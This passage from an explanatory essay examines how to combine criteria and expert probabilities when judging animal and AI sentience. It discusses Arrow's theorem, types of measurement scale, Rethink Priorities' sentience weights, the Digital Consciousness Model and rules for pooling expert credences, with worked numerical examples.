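In Sen's framework, each voter gives each option a number instead of a place in a ranking. For sentience, each candidate would get a score on each criterion. How much information a rule can use depends on which changes to the scores leave their meaning the same. Converting metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number and loses no information. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also moves the zero. If scores show only order, like the numbers on a list of favourite films, any change that keeps the order leaves their meaning the same.

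Sen required a rule to give the same ranking before and after any harmless change to the scores, because otherwise the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of units. A rule must ignore more of the information in the scores when more changes count as harmless. The table follows Okasha's account. For numerical scores, independence means that the order of two candidates depends only on their own scores.

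| Type of score | Harmless changes | Can a rule meet Arrow's conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable between criteria | Any change that keeps the order, chosen separately for each criterion | No |
| Cardinal, not comparable | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a number, chosen separately for each criterion | No |
| Cardinal, comparable | The same multiplication and addition for every criterion | Yes |
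| Ratio, separate units, negative scores allowed | Multiplying by a positive number, chosen separately for each criterion | No |
| Ratio, separate units, no negative scores | The same as in the row above | Yes |
| Ratio, comparable | The same multiplication for every criterion | Yes |
| Absolute | None | Yes |

Common verbal grades are another way out, because the middle-grade method compares them across criteria without using numbers at all.

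Cardinal scores show how far apart candidates are, but Arrow's theorem still applies if the unit and the zero are arbitrary. Suppose a snail scores 7 for learning and a worm scores 3. These scores could just as well be 100 and 0, or 1 and 0.9, so for two animals alone they show only which is ahead. A beetle with a score of 5 would allow the gaps to be compared, because the snail's lead over the worm is twice its lead over the beetle in any units. But independence means that the beetle's score cannot affect the order of the snail and the worm, so the rule can use only the order of each pair.

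If scores are comparable across criteria, any rescaling must multiply the scores on every criterion by the same number. A four-point lead on learning then always stays twice as large as a two-point lead on wound-tending, so a rule can add up the leads.

### Adding, multiplying and dividing

An invented example shows why the type of scale matters. Candidate A masters 10 learning tasks and tends a wound for 2 three-minute periods. Candidate B masters 4 tasks and tends its wound for 6 such periods. Measuring wound-tending in minutes rather than periods triples both candidates' scores for it. If the two scores are added, A leads 12 to 10 when wound-tending is measured in periods, but B leads 22 to 16 when it is measured in minutes.

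| | Learning | Wound-tending | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in periods | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| B, in periods | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| A, in minutes | 10 | 6 | 16 | 60 |
| B, in minutes | 4 | 18 | 22 | 72 |

Adding the scores puts A ahead in periods and B ahead in minutes, although the animals' behaviour is the same in either unit. Multiplying them puts B ahead in both, because the change of units triples both products. The ranking by product depends on the percentage difference between the animals on each criterion. B has 40 per cent of A's learning score and 300 per cent of its wound-tending score, so its product is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 times A's.

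A drawback of multiplying scores is that a single zero makes the whole product zero. An animal that masters a hundred tasks but never tends a wound scores zero, and ranks below one that masters a single task and tends its wound for a minute. This would make sense if every sentient animal had to tend its wounds, but an animal might feel pain and be unable to reach the wound.

The zero points also can't be arbitrary. If the learning score had an arbitrary zero, as Celsius temperature does, one could subtract 3 from both animals' learning scores without losing information. The products in periods would then be 7 × 2 = 14 for A and 1 × 6 = 6 for B, and the order would reverse. Negative scores are a worse problem, because an animal with scores of −3 and −2 has a product of 6 and ranks above an animal with two scores of 1, which violates weak Pareto.

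Another common method, which also removes the effect of units, is to divide each score by the highest score on that criterion and add the results. A gets 10/10 + 2/6 = 1.33 and B gets 4/10 + 6/6 = 1.4, so B leads. Adding a third candidate, C, with scores of 0 and 12 raises the highest wound-tending score to 12. A then gets 10/10 + 2/12 = 1.17, C gets 1 and B gets 4/10 + 6/12 = 0.9. The method breaks independence because A now leads and B is last, although their original scores have not changed.

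Rethink Priorities avoids this problem because it always divides by the human score, whatever other animals are on the list. But using humans as the reference can affect how animals rank when several models are averaged. In an invented example, one model gives pigs a welfare range of 0.5 and chickens 0.1, while another gives pigs 0.3 and chickens 0.6. The averages are 0.4 for pigs and 0.35 for chickens. If pigs are the reference instead, chickens score 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in the first model and 0.6/0.3 = 2 in the second. Their average is 1.1, which puts them above pigs, who score 1 in both models.

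One defense of using humans as the yardstick is that humans know their own feelings directly, so the models should agree on human experience and differ only on other animals. This is plausible, but it assumes a relationship between the models that no observation of pigs or chickens supports.

### Stegenga's objection and Okasha's reply

Stegenga accepted in 2015 that Sen's approach works when scores contain enough information, but argued that in science they rarely do. Okasha had suggested measuring simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters in an equation, which is an absolute scale. Stegenga replied that this works only for equations. In the 1940s, biologists debated whether genes consist of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Other criteria seem to allow only rankings. One might say that Lavoisier's theory of oxygen was more fruitful than the phlogiston theory,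 but not that the difference was larger than that between Aristotle's theory of motion and that of the medieval scholar Oresme.

He also argued that scores on different criteria are not comparable even when each has a good scale. Scientists usually measure accuracy by adding up the squares of the errors, where a lower total is better, but they could use fourth powers, and the choice can change which theory counts as more accurate. If one theory misses two observations by 3 units each, and another misses one by 4 and gets the other exactly right, the second theory has the lower total with squares (16 against 18) but the higher total with fourth powers (256 against 162).

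Okasha replied that Stegenga had conflated the choice of an accuracy measure with the question of which changes of scale are harmless once a measure is chosen. Sen's framework concerns only the second problem. Okasha also rejected Stegenga's claim that two criteria must share a scale to be compared. If simplicity and accuracy each have their own ratio scale, one can still say that a theory gains a larger percentage in simplicity than it loses in accuracy. The economists Tsui and Weymark proved in 1997 that such comparisons are enough to escape Arrow's theorem, provided no score is negative.

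Okasha otherwise saw little disagreement, since he had never said that the escape works everywhere. He dismissed one of Stegenga's examples, comparing the simplicity of Bohr's theory of the atom with that of a statistical model, because no scientist has to choose between the two. This reply is less helpful for sentience, because an assessor may well want to compare a bee with an octopus or an AI system, and a learning test that suits one of them may be impossible for another. A scale that works within a group of similar animals may therefore not extend to all the candidates.

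Okasha's main example of escaping Arrow's impossibility was Bayesian reasoning, in which a scientist multiplies a theory's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Probabilities have an absolute scale, and this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, as adapted to scores, except unrestricted domain. Okasha showed that the impossibility would return if the rule used only the order of the probabilities, so the restricted domain is not what makes the escape possible.

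Stegenga objected that a rule is still needed to turn criteria such as simplicity into probabilities, and that this rule would itself face Arrow's theorem. That is right if the rule starts from rankings, but Rethink Priorities' calculation starts from the probability that an animal has each trait, so the theorem does not apply to it. Stegenga does identify the weakest step in the calculation, though, which is getting from traits to sentience. For this step, the team needed to know how many traits a sentient animal is likely to have. Duffy concedes that nobody knows this, because humans are the only animals certain to be sentient, and that the analogy with Bayesian reasoning is therefore "not watertight".

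### Rizza's view

Rizza (2014), in *Arrow's theorem and theory choice*, agrees with Okasha that the theorem reflects a problem about information, but denies that the problem lies in the rule's inputs. According to Gaertner, Rizza blames the independence condition, which makes a rule ignore information that the rankings already contain. *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, by the mathematician Donald Saari, also gives Arrow's result a harmless interpretation.

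For example, in the first majority cycle, with the snail, the beetle and the worm, the votes would have been the same if two of the criteria had been incoherent, each putting the snail above the beetle, the beetle above the worm and the worm above the snail, and the third had been incoherent in the opposite direction. A rule that counts votes on one pair at a time can't distinguish these cases. Since each animal came first once, second once and last once, a rule that uses whole rankings can declare a three-way tie.

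Rizza's solution needs no new measurements, but the choice of comparison species can affect the result, as the choice of language models did in Gordienko and colleagues' rankings by average place. Anyone who finds that unacceptable for animals has to look for richer scores.

### Criteria with different types of scale

Sentience traits are measured on several types of scale. The experiment on injured ants measured a temperature, which is cardinal in Celsius. The number of neurons is a count. Researchers can measure reversal learning, in which an animal has to stop doing something that used to bring a reward, by counting the trials the animal needs. Parental care is much harder to score. Rethink Priorities could not see how to quantify the difference between human and chicken parents without assumptions that would probably favour humans.

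Stegenga suggested that one non-arbitrary way to compare an ordinal criterion with a cardinal one is to reduce both to rankings, but this makes Arrow's theorem apply again. He knew of no research on mixed scales. Okasha pointed to papers by Khmelnitskaya (1996) and by Khmelnitskaya and Weymark (2000), and suggested that their results could apply to theories. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024), the philosophers Brian Hedden and Jacob Nebel discuss a theorem of Khmelnitskaya's, which shows that plausible conditions for combining different types of scale are inconsistent. They argue that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement.

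For example, suppose researchers can only rank three kinds of animal on learning, but know what percentage of injured animals of each kind tend their wounds. These percentages are on an absolute scale.

| | Learning | Wound-tending |
|---|---|---|
| A | Third | 50% |
| B | Second | 35% |
| C | First | 20% |

A natural rule would rank by wound-tending when the gap is large, say more than 20 percentage points, and by learning otherwise. B then beats A, because the gap is only 15 points and B learns better. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because it leads by 30 points in wound-tending, so the rule produces a cycle.

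A rule with a fixed boundary avoids the cycle. If animals above 40 per cent rank above all the others, and learning decides the order on each side of the boundary, the ranking is A, C, B. This rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and neither criterion is a dictator. It resembles Nguyen's rule for fixed criteria and has a similar fault. An animal at 41 per cent ranks above one at 39 per cent however much better the second learns, while the difference between 41 and 100 per cent matters only if two animals tie on learning.

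### Measured and stipulated numbers

A scale can measure a trait precisely without measuring sentience precisely. An octopus and a pig each have roughly half a per cent as many neurons as a human, but this is little evidence of whether their capacities for feeling are equal. Okasha makes a related point about Sen's framework. A comparison may be meaningful in the technical sense, which is that no harmless change of scale would reverse it, and still have no purpose.

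Rethink Priorities put its traits on a common scale by treating each one as present or absent. It accepts that many traits come in degrees, and says its estimates could change significantly if reversal learning had ten levels and shrimps reached only the second. They could also change if having a concept of oneself were ten times as important as parental care. Adding up the traits requires assumptions about their levels and relative importance. These assumptions let the scoring rule avoid Arrow's theorem, but they are not based on any measurement of how strongly each trait indicates sentience.

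The judgements about single traits contain information that a ranking would lose. A reviewer who chooses "likely yes" instead of "lean yes" is reporting stronger evidence that the animal has the trait, and later research could show whether such judgements tend to be right. Nobody can check the weight of five given to important traits in the same way, yet changing it can reverse the order of two animals. Suppose one animal has two important traits and one ordinary trait, and another has one important trait and seven ordinary ones. With a weight of five, the second animal scores higher, by 12 to 11, but with a weight of seven, the first does, by 15 to 14.

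Stipulated numbers can still be useful if readers can change them. Duffy published the program and invited others to try different exponents. Rethink Priorities calls its estimates "placeholders", which is fair. They give a charity something better than an unwritten guess and show which assumptions matter most. But a charity should not treat a small difference between two of the estimates as a finding about the animals.

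### The return of Kuhn's problem

Okasha acknowledged that once scores carry enough information, many rules meet Arrow's conditions, so scientists again face Kuhn's problem of having several acceptable rules and no way to choose among them. Economists have found further conditions that pick out a particular rule for society, such as adding up everyone's welfare or going by the welfare of the worst-off person. Okasha doubts that these conditions would be defensible for choosing between theories. The worst-off rule would be hard to defend for sentience too, since it would judge every animal by the criterion on which it scores lowest.

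Multiplication also has many variants. In the earlier example, B beat A whatever units were used. If the assessor thinks learning is more important and squares that score before multiplying, A gets 10² × 2 = 200 and B gets 4² × 6 = 96, so A wins whatever units are used. The result still depends on how much weight the assessor gives each criterion.

The choice of exponent in Rethink Priorities' own calculation can also change the ranking. With an exponent of 1/4, ants rank above black soldier flies, at 0.234 against 0.218. A rough calculation from the published medians suggests that with 1/6 the flies would rank higher, at about 0.25 against 0.24, because they have a higher starting probability and the traits lower it less when the exponent is smaller. Duffy considers the two exponents equally justified, so two careful analysts with the same evidence could rank these insects differently. Both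 would rank pigs above bees, because pigs have a higher starting probability and stronger evidence from traits.

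## Probabilities of consciousness in AI systems

A chatbot can describe a toothache convincingly because it has learned from what people write, so its reports of pain are poor evidence that it feels any. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues looked instead for signs suggested by neuroscientific theories of consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) counts 14 indicators in their list. These come from several theories, including global workspace theory, recurrent processing theory, higher-order theories (on which a conscious mind represents its own mental states) and attention schema theory (on which it keeps a model of its own attention). Butlin and colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with all the indicators.

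Daily Nous' *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (2023) sets out three assumptions. The first is computational functionalism, the view that brains produce consciousness by carrying out the right computations, which a computer might carry out too. The second is that neuroscientific theories of consciousness are broadly on the right track. The third is that checking for the functions these theories describe is more promising than judging by behaviour.

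In the group's 2025 journal paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, the indicators "inform credences", or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, about particular systems. The assessor sets these credences by judgement, not by a formula. Simply counting indicators would be misleading, because an indicator's weight can differ between theories. According to ANU's *Are animals and AI conscious?*, most of the indicators are necessary for consciousness on only one theory and merely suggestive on others. If a system lacks such an indicator, it is not conscious on that theory, but the absence is weaker evidence on the others.

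### The Digital Consciousness Model

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) presents a Rethink Priorities model that uses formulas to combine 206 indicators under 13 "stances", or views about what counts as evidence of consciousness. Seven of these are scientific theories or versions of them. The other six are more general outlooks, such as judging a system by its similarity to living organisms (Biological Analogy), the richness of its information processing (Cognitive Complexity) or whether talking to it feels like talking to a person (Person-like).

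The calculation has four steps:

1. Experts estimate the probability that a system has each indicator, such as an internal representation of itself.
2. A program uses these probabilities to draw hundreds of complete lists, in which each indicator is either present or absent.
3. For each list and each stance, the program works out how probable it is that the system has broader features, such as self-modelling, and then how probable it is that the system is conscious.
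4. The program combines the results of the 13 stances, giving more weight to those that experts find more plausible.

Every system starts with the same prior, the probability of consciousness before any evidence. Shiller and colleagues set it at 1/6, partly because this makes the differences between systems easy to see. They compared humans, chickens, the leading language models of 2024 (such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' words into questions. Sixteen experts answered at least some of the questions about language models, and two answered those about chickens. The team itself supplied the answers for humans and ELIZA.

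| System | Median probability of consciousness | Medians under single stances | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 28 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.82 | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.03 at most | 0.05 |

The evidence counts against consciousness in the language models, but much less strongly than it does in ELIZA's case. Four stances raised the probability for language models above 1/6. Cognitive Complexity gave the highest probability, 0.57. Biological Analogy and a theory that ties consciousness to electromagnetic fields gave the lowest, 0.02.

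The paper describes the combined result as a weighted average, but the 0.08 is the median of the combined model runs, and the average must be higher. The median was 0.57 for one stance, more than 1/6 for three and at least 0.02 for the other nine, so with equal weights the 13 medians average at least 0.096.

Shiller and colleagues do not endorse 8 per cent as the chance that these models are conscious, because the figure depends heavily on the prior. They are more confident in the order of the four systems and in the direction of the evidence. The language models are also out of date. According to a note in the paper, *The Economist* used the same stances and indicators with newer data in August 2026.

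### Consciousness is not sentience

The model estimates the probability of consciousness, meaning any subjective experience. Sentience is narrower. A system that saw colours but never felt anything good or bad would be conscious without being sentient. Simple Valence, one of the 13 stances, is based on states that represent things as good or bad, but it uses them as a sign of consciousness in general. *From cacophony to hierarchy* mentions that in 2024 Campero compiled a separate list of indicators for good and bad experiences.

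To get a probability of sentience, an assessor has to multiply the probability of consciousness by the probability that a conscious system of this kind has good or bad feelings. With an invented figure of 0.5 for the second probability, the 0.08 for language models would become 0.04. This step can also change a ranking. Suppose one system has a 0.3 chance of being conscious and, if conscious, a 0.2 chance of having such feelings, while another has chances of 0.2 and 0.8. The second system is more likely to be sentient (0.16 compared with 0.06), even though it is less likely to be conscious.

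Readers of *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)*, a summary by the model's authors, raised the point that showing an AI system to be conscious would not show that it has feelings that matter much for how people should treat it, and Shiller agreed.

### Why Bayesian reasoning escapes Arrow's theorem

If each stance only ranked the four systems, Arrow's theorem would apply to any rule for combining the rankings. In this case, majority voting would still produce a consistent ranking, by this report's own check. Humans rank first under all 13 stances, and chickens rank above ELIZA under all 13 and above the language models under 11. Majority voting therefore puts humans first and chickens second, and the remaining two systems cannot form a cycle. But if the 13 stances ranked three chatbots with different designs, the majority preferences could well form a cycle.

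The model avoids this risk because its inputs are probabilities, which have an absolute scale. Okasha's example uses a Bayesian rule that ranks hypotheses by prior times likelihood. The table applies this rule to three hypotheses about an AI system, with invented figures.

| Prior × likelihood | Sentient | Neutral experiences only | No experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
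| Case 2 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |

Ranking hypotheses by the product of their prior and likelihood meets weak Pareto, because a hypothesis that is higher on both always has a higher product. It meets independence in the form that applies to scores, because the order of two hypotheses depends only on their own priors and likelihoods. Neither criterion is a dictator, because when the two disagree, the overall ranking sometimes follows the likelihoods and sometimes the priors.

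Both criteria rank the hypotheses in the same order in the two cases, yet the overall rankings are opposite. A rule that used only the order of the probabilities would have to give the same answer in both, and Okasha proved that the impossibility returns for such a rule. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and the priors must add up to 1, but these limits do not exclude any profile of rankings. An increasing function can map any scores into the range from 0 to 1, and dividing each prior by the total makes the priors add up to 1. Neither step changes the order. An acceptable rule for the order of probabilities would therefore yield an acceptable rule for every profile, which Arrow proved impossible.

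(There is a complication when three hypotheses cover every possibility, as in the table. Two of the priors then determine the third, which makes independence for scores too weak for the proof. The result still holds if independence refers to rankings, as it did in Arrow's theorem.)

Likelihood ratios are a simple way to combine many signs. The assessor turns the prior into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio for each sign, and turns the result back into a probability. A prior of 1/6 means odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2. In the Digital Consciousness Model, finding a feature of moderate evidential strength multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and finding it absent multiplies them by 0.55. Finding one such feature raises the odds to 0.48, a probability of 0.32. Finding a second raises them to 1.15, a probability of 0.54.

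### Overlapping indicators and guessed likelihoods

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the features are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that once we know whether the system is conscious, finding one feature does not make another more or less likely. If the second feature always accompanied the first, finding it would add nothing, and the probability should stay at 0.32. The error grows with the number of features. Ten features, each with a ratio of 2.4, would multiply the odds by about 6,300 if they were independent, but by only 2.4 if they always occurred together.

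Shiller and colleagues assume independence at each level of their model and admit that this is unrealistic. They compare treating related evidence as independent to checking a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. Grouping the indicators reduces the problem. For example, a language model might pass 20 tests of grammar and two tests of understanding. In their model, the 20 tests can show at most that the system is good at grammar, which is one part of its ability with language. But their model also treats the broad features as independent, although some theories require two features together and give no weight to either alone.

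A different assumption has the opposite effect. When the program draws a list, it determines separately whether each indicator is present, even for indicators that experts would expect to find together. This makes lists with nearly all or nearly none of the indicators rarer than they should be.

The likelihood ratios are judgements that nobody has been able to test. Shiller and colleagues graded each feature on "support", which is how much more common it is in conscious systems than in others, and "demandingness", which is how rare it is in systems that are not conscious. They assigned numbers to the grades and increased the support for the most demanding features because they considered rare features stronger evidence. As a result, a feature with "weak" support and "overwhelming" demandingness has a likelihood ratio of 9.8, higher than the 6.7 for a feature graded "strong" on both, which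 an assessor who chose "weak" might not expect.

The team tested the effect of the grades by merging them into fewer categories for 11 of the stances. The direction of the results and the order of the systems stayed similar, but some probabilities changed a lot. Under global workspace theory, the probability for humans fell from about 0.8 to about 0.4. The exact probabilities therefore deserve little trust. Where even the rough strength of the evidence is unknown, Lehtinen's advice not to combine it is still reasonable.

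### Combining the probabilities of several experts

Pooling, or combining several probability judgements into one, raises new problems even when everyone reasons perfectly from their own starting point. Suppose one expert gives an AI system a 0.2 chance of being conscious and another gives it 0.8. Both then learn of new evidence and agree that its likelihood ratio is 4.

If the experts each update on the evidence and then average their probabilities, the sceptic's odds rise from 0.25 to 1 (a probability of 0.5) and the believer's rise from 4 to 16 (a probability of 0.94), which gives an average of 0.72. If they average first, they start from 0.5, and the same evidence raises this to 0.80. The difference comes only from the order of the two steps.

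*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) shows how this can cost a group money. In its example, a company's board is split into two equal camps. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses the figures. Both camps consider the outcomes independent, so both see a 5/9 chance that exactly one factory succeeds. The board pays $20,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if this happens.

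The anvil factory then fails. The average credence that balloons will succeed is still 1/2, so the board pays $18,000 for a second bet, which returns $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board has now spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whatever happens. If the anvil factory had succeeded, a mirror-image bet would have caused the same loss. A board that averaged the camps' probabilities before updating would have put balloons' chance of success at 5/9 after the anvil factory failed and refused the second bet.

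No other simple rule avoids every such problem. As Russell and colleagues report, McConway (1981) and Wagner (1982) independently proved that if a group's credence in a statement depends only on the members' credences in that statement, and in the same way for every statement, then it must be a weighted average of those credences. But taking a weighted average before updating gives the same result as taking it afterwards only if one member has all the weight.

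Allowing the rule to treat different statements differently does not help. Russell and colleagues show that no rule meets these three conditions:

- The group's credence in a statement depends only on the members' credences in that statement.
- Pooling and then updating gives the same result as updating and then pooling.
- No member's credences always become the group's.

The first condition resembles Arrow's independence and the third is a form of non-dictatorship, but the inputs are now probabilities. Using probabilities instead of rankings therefore avoids Arrow's theorem, but some reasonable demands on a pooling rule still conflict. The results require at least three possibilities, but they can still apply to a yes-or-no question such as whether an AI system is conscious. Before a test, the system may be conscious or not and may pass or fail, which makes four possibilities.

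Averaging experts' credences can also create a correlation that none of them believes in. Suppose one expert gives each of two indicators a 0.2 chance of being present, another gives each a 0.8 chance, and both consider the indicators independent. Their credences that both indicators are present are 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. But the average credence for each indicator is 0.5, so independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* (Lehrer and Wagner 1983) discusses this conflict. With at least five possibilities, the first condition on the list is incompatible with always preserving independence, unless the group adopts one member's credences.

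### Geometric pooling

Geometric pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of adding them. With two experts of equal weight, the group takes the square root of the product for each possibility and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Credences of 0.2 and 0.8 pool to 0.5. After the evidence, the experts' credences become 0.5 and 0.94, which pool to 0.80. Updating the pooled 0.5 on the same evidence also gives 0.80, so the group gets the same result whether it pools or updates first.

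The drawback is that the result can depend on how finely the group divides the possibilities. In this invented example, two experts agree about sentience and disagree about the alternatives:

| | Sentient | Neutral experiences only | No experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| Expert B | 2/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 |

If the group considers only "sentient" and "not sentient", geometric pooling gives sentience a probability of 2/7, or 29 per cent, the same as each expert's. If the group uses all three columns, the square root of the product of the two experts' probabilities is 2/7 in each column, and rescaling gives each column a probability of 1/3. The pooled probability of sentience rises to 33 per cent, although neither expert has new evidence and both still put it at 29 per cent.

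Russell and colleagues proved that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. No rule can at once make the order of pooling and updating irrelevant, treat all experts alike, treat all possibilities alike and accept any probability on which everyone agrees. The same table gives a short proof, worked out here. The group must accept the agreed 2/7 for sentience. The other two columns mirror each other, so the group must split the remaining 5/7 equally between them, giving each 5/14. If everyone then learns that the system has experiences of some kind, Expert A's credence in sentience becomes 1/3 and Expert B's becomes 2/3. These also mirror each other, so the pooled credence must be 1/2. But updating the group's earlier credences gives 4/14 ÷ (4/14 + 5/14) = 4/9.

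Averaging violates the first of these conditions, and geometric pooling violates the last. Geometric pooling also gives each expert a veto, because the pooled probability is zero if any one of them is certain that no computer can be conscious. The veto would be a serious fault in a model that includes theories on which consciousness requires living cells. But geometric pooling may be the better choice for an assessor who expects a steady flow of new evidence and whose experts all leave some room for doubt.

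### Fixed weights on theories

Averaging the experts' credences before or after updating on the evidence gives the same result if each expert's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave that evidence. In the example with credences of 0.2 and 0.8, suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.8 if the system is conscious and 0.2 if it is not. The sceptic then expected it with a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the believer with a probability of 0.68. If the experts started with equal weights, their new weights are 0.32 and 0.68, and the average of their updated credences is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80, the same as when they averaged first. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the pooled credence now depends on the experts' past predictions as well as their present credences.

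The Digital Consciousness Model gives each stance a fixed weight, the average of thirteen experts' ratings of its plausibility from 0 to 10. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that they combine the stances "in a non-Bayesian way", although the calculation within each stance is Bayesian. Someone who updated the combined probability on a newly discovered indicator could therefore get a different answer from someone who reran the whole model with that indicator included.

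There is a good argument for keeping the weights fixed when the evidence is about AI systems. Suppose two stances have equal weight and agree that 10 per cent of systems without consciousness have some feature. On the first stance, 80 per cent of conscious systems have it, and on the second only 10 per cent do. If an AI system turns out to have the feature, its probability of consciousness rises from 1/6 to 0.62 on the first stance and stays at 1/6 on the second. With fixed weights, the average is 0.39. If the weights were also updated on the evidence, the first stance would gain weight because the feature was more likely on that stance, and the average would be 0.47.

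That engineers built a feature into an AI system is a strange reason to believe a theory of consciousness. If a discovery about the system has no bearing on which theory is true, the weight given to each stance should stay the same, and probability theory requires updating each stance's probability that the system is conscious before averaging them.

Evidence about humans is different because everyone already accepts that humans are conscious. Humans received a probability of consciousness of 0.96 under Biological Analogy and 0.60 under the purest form of recurrent processing theory. If the two stances started with equal weights and these figures were fair predictions, knowing that humans are conscious would shift the weights to 0.62 and 0.38. This would lower the result for language models, because recurrent processing is one of the four stances that favoured them. Shiller and colleagues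 agree that a low score for humans may be a reason to doubt a stance. But they explain that such scores mostly reflect a lack of good indicators for the stance, so an automatic adjustment would penalise theories that are merely hard to test. Laboratory experiments that test theories against each other are a better reason to change the weights.

Averaging also makes it hard to separate the strength of the evidence from the prior, because the same evidence can appear to favour consciousness, count against it or do neither, depending on the prior. In another invented example, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 on one stance and 1/4 on another, and the stances have equal weight. With a prior of 0.5, the updated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the average is still 0.5. With a prior of 1/6 (about 0.17), they are 0.44 and 0.05, and the average rises to 0.25. With a prior of 5/6 (about 0.83),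 the average falls to 0.75.

Shiller and colleagues found no such reversal in their combined results for the priors they tried, but the published likelihood ratio for humans depends on the prior. The ratio is 28 with a prior of 1/6, while the posterior probability of 0.95 that they report for a prior of 1/2 implies a ratio of 19.

The experts who set the weights disagreed widely, with ratings of Biological Analogy running from 0 to 9. Using their average ratings instead of equal weights left the result for language models at 0.08, but someone who trusted only Cognitive Complexity would put it at 0.57. Shiller defended the averages as an attempt at a consensus that people with different views could accept, even if each found it flawed. A reader of the *Introduction* objected that averaging can hide ignorance. If seven-year-olds had to choose between three formulas for gravity, the average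 of their answers would be far from the truth, and the sensible response would be more research. The objection is strongest against a single combined figure, and the paper partly addresses it by publishing the result for each stance.

### Pooling evidence before credences

*Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) proposes that groups combine their evidence before they combine their credences. In its example, Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen 10 tosses, 3 of them heads. Both estimate the chance of heads at 0.3, so any average of their estimates is also 0.3, but a single probability doesn't show how easily new evidence should change it. If ten more tosses all came up heads, the overall share of heads would be 40 out of 110 for Ahmed and 13 out of 20 for Beatrice.

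The proposal also deals with overlapping evidence. If Beatrice's ten tosses were separate from Ahmed's hundred, the group has seen 110 tosses, 33 of them heads, but if her ten were among his hundred, the group has seen only 100.

Whether experts' evidence is shared or independent also matters when combining their probabilities that an AI system is conscious. Suppose two experts start at 0.5 and each finds evidence of consciousness with a likelihood ratio of 4, so both arrive at 0.8. The group's probability should also be 0.8 if they found the same evidence, but 0.94 if their evidence was independent, because the combined ratio is then 16. Averaging gives 0.8 in both cases. The Digital Consciousness Model averages experts' estimates for each indicator in this way, so their agreement doesn't strengthen the combined estimate even if they ran different tests on the same language model.

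Experts can follow this proposal only if they can share their evidence and identify the overlap. Babic and colleagues accept that when the evidence is inaccessible, their method can be used to judge whether a pooled credence is reasonable, but not to calculate one. The method also helps less when experts have read the same studies and still disagree, because their disagreement then comes from their priors. Much of the dispute about AI consciousness seems to be like this. For example, someone who thinks that only living things can be conscious and someone who thinks that the right program is enough may agree on every fact about how a language model works.

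Experts who disagree about whether an AI system is conscious could report a range instead of a single probability. If their credences are 0.2 and 0.8, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves the ends of the range to 0.5 and about 0.94. Each end is updated separately and the credences are never pooled, so the experts don't have to decide whether to pool before or after updating. However, a wide range may not settle what to do. It may also never narrow, since an expert who starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence.

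Comparing systems stance by stance loses less information than comparing their ranges. The ranges of medians for humans and chickens overlap, because the median for chickens under some stances is higher than the median for humans under others, but humans have the higher median under every stance. An assessor who ranks one system above another only when it is higher under all 13 stances can put humans above chickens and chickens above ELIZA. The assessor can't rank chickens against the language models of 2024, because the language models are higher under Cognitive Complexity and Person-like, while chickens are higher under the other 11 stances.
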